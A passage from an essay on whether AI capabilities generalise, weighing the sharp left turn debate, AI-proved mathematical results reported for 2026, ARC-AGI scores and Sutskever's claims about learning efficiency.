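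AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than training millions of small ones and discarding what each has learned. Pope therefore expects no similar leap from the same cause, though he thinks AI could still advance quickly if AIs did AI research or collected their own training data. He also argues that human abilities became broad because culture supplied broader training data, not because the brain changed. On this view, a modern child learns different lessons from the ones a forager learned, rather than applying a forager's training to unfamiliar tasks.

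This last point is right, and it also applies to chess grandmasters. But culture could explain the speed of the human leap without explaining why a child can learn the lessons when a chimpanzee can't.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that the human case must be some evidence about AI. He argued that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have expected slower progress from AI too. He also thinks that AIs doing AI research would closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, the process Pope credits with humanity's leap in progress. Pope replied in a comment on the post that evolution and AI development can share causes that play different roles in each, so an outcome in one needn't carry over to the other. That is true, but it only justifies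 giving the human case less weight.

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope saw no leap to come because language models already shared ideas as easily as people do. But Byrnes argues that the models publicly available in January 2025 could not build on their own best ideas without limit, because nothing they worked out in a conversation changed their weights. He contrasts them with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics.

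*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* presents Byrnes's view as a middle position. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. In his view, the important factor is how long a learner keeps learning without anyone checking the results, whether or not its predecessors' knowledge died with them.

Byrnes accepted that AI could already learn mathematics in an open-ended way when a program checked its proofs, much as a chess program can improve by playing itself. He thought this was much harder in subjects such as law and military strategy, where no program can check the work and people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but that claim is now out of date.

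## Trained networks on open problems: mathematics, research and unfamiliar tasks

Less than two years after Byrnes wrote that, AI models had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The training data could not have contained the answers, because nobody knew them. Several people had also made forecasts before these results, so hindsight is less of a problem here than with human science.

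### Is mathematics like Go?

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which tasks AI could do by "shallow" thinking. Yudkowsky's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he thought mostly remixed sentences it had read. In his view, deep thinking included discarding the assumptions behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. It also meant doing this in unfamiliar subjects, where a model couldn't practise on a billion examples.

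Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Go had required new methods after chess, and he expected mathematics to require new methods too, but with a smaller change. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, but thought it might not be as shallow as Go.

He was more doubtful about science. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers, and he thought much the same about GPT-5. He couldn't rule out a skilful scientist that had "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", but it would have surprised him.

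In another part of the exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to describing the result that followed. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with AI designing microscopic machines, which he considered a different order of problem.

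Many later forecasts did worse. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine it would find the proofs itself within five years. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), his co-blogger Gasarch recalls suggesting in May 2026 that AI results might stay rare. On 1 September, Gasarch promised to write about them once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He and Fortnow agreed that this might take a while, but OpenAI announced the first such solution a week later.

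Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that forecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but it came in November 2026.

### Three results in six weeks

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which you set switches to satisfy a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Thirty switches have about a billion settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods avoid checking every setting, but under the hypothesis the work must still multiply by at least some fixed factor for each extra switch.

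Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out smaller factors, it is about

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *n* is the number of switches and *C* is a constant. The fraction shrinks as *n* grows, so each extra switch eventually adds less work than any fixed factor would. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches a half only when *n* is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm simply tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions. No computer could store such a puzzle, but many theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work.

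The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. Below a million, its estimate is too high by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and that the error in general never grows much faster than the square root of the number. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis.

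They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, and several independent checking programs accepted it. People can't yet read it as an argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

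The third result settled the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. When a globe turns on its axis, the axis stays where it is and the plane through the equator turns within itself. Both are invariant subspaces, meaning that the movement maps each into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every movement of a certain kind in infinitely many dimensions has a subspace like this. Claude constructed one of these movements that doesn't. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of the proof for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and it passed all three of the proof checkers they ran.

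### How much did people help?

| Result | What people did |
|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic's version) | Nothing towards the core algorithm, then helped to present it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guided the search |
| Invariant subspace problem | Confirmed the argument and improved its presentation |

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved it to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This looks like a collaboration, and it is hard to say how far either would have got alone.

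Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a clearer case. A Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. That is roughly ten million words, which would take someone talking eight hours a day about five months to say. A mathematician might easily spend that long on a hard problem. The model therefore doesn't seem to have made up for shallow ideas by producing a vast number of them, although the figure may leave out failed attempts.

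People still chose the problems, and they chose ones that others had already stated precisely. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That is still a remarkable rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve.

Two companies' models independently refuted the same hypothesis within weeks of each other, which suggests that most of what they needed was already available, as it was when Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection. Humans soon found simpler refutations. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. However, they already knew the hypothesis was false, which makes a refutation much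 easier to find.

### Old parts and a new trick

OpenAI's October release included a faster way to multiply very large numbers. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) explains how much of the method is familiar, which helps show what the AI added.

To multiply 1234 by 5678, a child multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes 16 small products. If she leaves the carrying until the end, her column totals are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. For two numbers with a million digits each, this method would take a trillion small products.

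Computers avoid most of this work with the fast Fourier transform, which converts each list of digits into a new list. Multiplying the two new lists entry by entry and converting the result back gives the column totals. The work grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n* instead of *n*², so a million digits take about 20 million steps. Researchers widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible, but the AI's algorithm needs very slightly less work.

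| Step in the new algorithm | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Convert the digits, multiply entry by entry and convert back | Standard method |
| Arrange 15 numbers in a 3-by-5 grid, so that short transforms of the rows and columns replace one long transform | Standard method |
| Break each short transform into operations on pairs of numbers | Rader's and Bluestein's algorithms |
| Do the rows and columns at the same time, so that their operations on pairs line up and form a Walsh transform | The AI's paper |
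| Do a huge batch of Walsh transforms with slightly less work than usual | The AI's paper |

A Walsh transform starts with numbers at the corners of a cube. It mixes the two numbers at the ends of every left-to-right edge, then does the same for the front-to-back edges, and then for the top-to-bottom edges. A cube has three directions, so this takes three rounds. The algorithm uses cubes with many more dimensions, but the idea is the same.

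The AI's paper labels a half-finished cube by the directions already done. A cube normally goes from 000 to 111, but it can start at any label if it finishes at the opposite one, such as 100 to 011. Two cubes with the same label can also swap their contents through a few additions and subtractions.

Suppose one cube starts at 100 and should finish at 011, and another starts at 000 and should finish at 111. If they swap contents along the way, the first cube's numbers only have to get from 100 to 111, and the second's from 000 to 011, which takes four rounds in total instead of six. But cubes need matching labels to swap, and with just two cubes, getting the labels to match uses up the two rounds saved. With a huge batch of high-dimensional cubes, the algorithm saves slightly more rounds than the matching uses.

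Most of this work recombines known mathematics, but part of it is new. Everyone had started these transforms from the same place, and the AI dropped that assumption and introduced labels to keep track of the consequences. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky meant by throwing away old generalisations and finding new ways to represent a question. Human mathematicians also recombine known ideas, and Gasarch suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that somebody already knew.

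Whether the AI did this "shallowly", as Ngo predicted, is harder to say. Yudkowsky observed that AI surprises people earliest on tasks that turn out to need less depth than they expected. That may be true, but if every task AI masters is then considered shallow, nobody can test the forecast that AI will stick to shallow tasks. The testable parts of both men's forecasts did well, as AI succeeded at mathematics and GPT-4 did not become a reliable author of science papers.

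The Riemann hypothesis could be a better test of depth. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians valued it partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains either. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If his proof is correct, one person was able to solve the problem using human methods.

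### Choosing what to try

A mathematician who writes a proof in Lean finds out at once whether it works. Most researchers have no such immediate check and must decide which experiment is worth running before they know the result.

The proofs of 2026 are poor evidence of this kind of judgement, because a program could check each attempt. A better test would be to give a model and some human experts the same open question, let each of them design experiments, and have the same coding program run all the experiments. Whoever reached a given result with the least computing would have shown the best judgement.

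AI research would be the easiest subject for such a test. People publish a great deal about it, most experiments run entirely on computers, and the results are usually numbers. A model that did well at AI research might still do badly at biology, because a biologist whose experiments each take a year gets far less feedback on her choices, and so would a model that learned from her.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed subjects with too few examples to learn from. Ngo suggested training another narrow system to supply the missing simulations, but Yudkowsky replied that there wouldn't be enough examples to train that system either. His reply is convincing for subjects where experiments are slow and simulations too expensive. Mathematics avoids the problem because a proof checker can judge as many attempts as a model can make.

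Even in mathematics, though, making more attempts helps with only some questions. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, and a recipe for combining solutions turns it into infinitely many others whose coordinates are fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions of this kind that you need to start from, which is 1 for this curve.

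In 2024 the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun announced a curve of rank at least 29. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. A longer search might find a curve of higher rank, but it can't answer that question, since failing to find one might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

Fortnow thinks that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He may be right, but he no longer tries to predict what AI will prove next.

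### Skill and the speed of learning

None of these results shows how easily the models would pick up something new. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is what intelligence is. He defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills, across a range of tasks. A system can buy almost any amount of skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, so skill alone says little. Leaving out the details, his formula comes to

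intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience))

where the average covers skills that the system has actually acquired. "Difficulty of generalising" means how far the test goes beyond the practice. Suppose two students reach the same standard in a language, one after 200 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. If they started with the same knowledge and took the same test, the first scores ten times as high on the part of the formula that depends on experience. By this measure, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could reflect either great intelligence or enormous practice.

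Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to keep practice and knowledge roughly equal across solvers. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For instance, a blue square might drop to the bottom of the grid in one pair, and a red square in another. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, counting, shapes and purposes, much like the early knowledge that Spelke studies in infants.

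Early language models scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, but it used 172 times as much computing as in a run that scored 75.7%. A harder version came out in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles in two attempts or fewer, while the leading models scored only a few per cent. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it.

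The third version, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. People could complete all the games, but the best models at the time scored below 1%. This shows that systems could be very good at mathematics and programming while still being slow to work out a simple game. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the scores don't show what AI can do now.

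The two earlier versions also looked like measures of general ability. Every model failed them at first, and then models mastered each one within a few years. Critics can say that developers trained their models on similar puzzles, which is probably part of the explanation. In that case, the scores measure the kind of skill gained through practice that Chollet wanted to rule out.

### Do people have a better way of learning?

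Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalise far worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

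Sutskever accepts that people learn quickly in seeing, hearing and moving about largely because evolution prepared them. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but his ancestors had been judging distances and avoiding obstacles for millions of years. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics and programming, though, and people learn those well too. He concludes that people probably have a better method of learning, and not just better built-in knowledge.

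This is close to Wallace's puzzle, except that Sutskever uses it as evidence about the mechanism. It is a good argument against knowledge that evolution built in for mathematics, but a weaker one against knowledge built in for other purposes. Readers use visual circuits that are much older than writing, and a child learning to add can rely on a sense of quantity that she shares with monkeys. If old knowledge of space, causes and quantities can help with algebra, a quick pupil may have a head start, with or without a better method.

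People are also not especially quick at learning mathematics. They need nearly twenty years to reach the point where they can do research, with teachers who follow a syllabus that other people spent centuries improving. But they learn from far less material than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 70,000 for each of those words. This comparison overstates the gap, because Llama 3 learned dozens of subjects and several languages, but no plausible correction would remove it.

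Sutskever's claim is about how much practice a learner needs, not what it can eventually do, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute it. But they make it matter less to anyone who only wants to know which problems AI can solve.

### Inside or outside the training distribution?

The individual problems were outside the models' training, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, but the activity of doing mathematics was within it. Developers train the models on a vast amount of human mathematics and on problems whose answers a program can check. Similarly, a chess grandmaster is doing something he has practised even when he plays a game that nobody has played before.

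The controlled tests suggest a level in between. Sun and colleagues distinguished between harder problems, new combinations of skills and new strategies, and found that their small model improved mainly on harder problems. The multiplication algorithm combines several known methods and adds a new strategy, so larger models have clearly got further along this scale. The companies don't publish their training data, so nobody outside them knows how much training on similar problems the larger models had. We therefore can't tell whether these models generalise better than the small one or have simply had more varied training.

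Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, by contrast, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", although in 2021 he had been relaxed about AI proving it. His two remarks are compatible, because a proof could warn of danger without being dangerous itself. But how reliable that warning is depends on how closely the ability to prove theorems is linked to the ability to do other things.

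Researchers could test that link by leaving whole subjects out of the training data. For example, they could train a model only on text written before 1900 and see whether it could work out relativity from the experiments that puzzled physicists at the time. But far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models learn from, so if such a model failed, it might be because it couldn't go beyond its training or because it had too little text to learn from.
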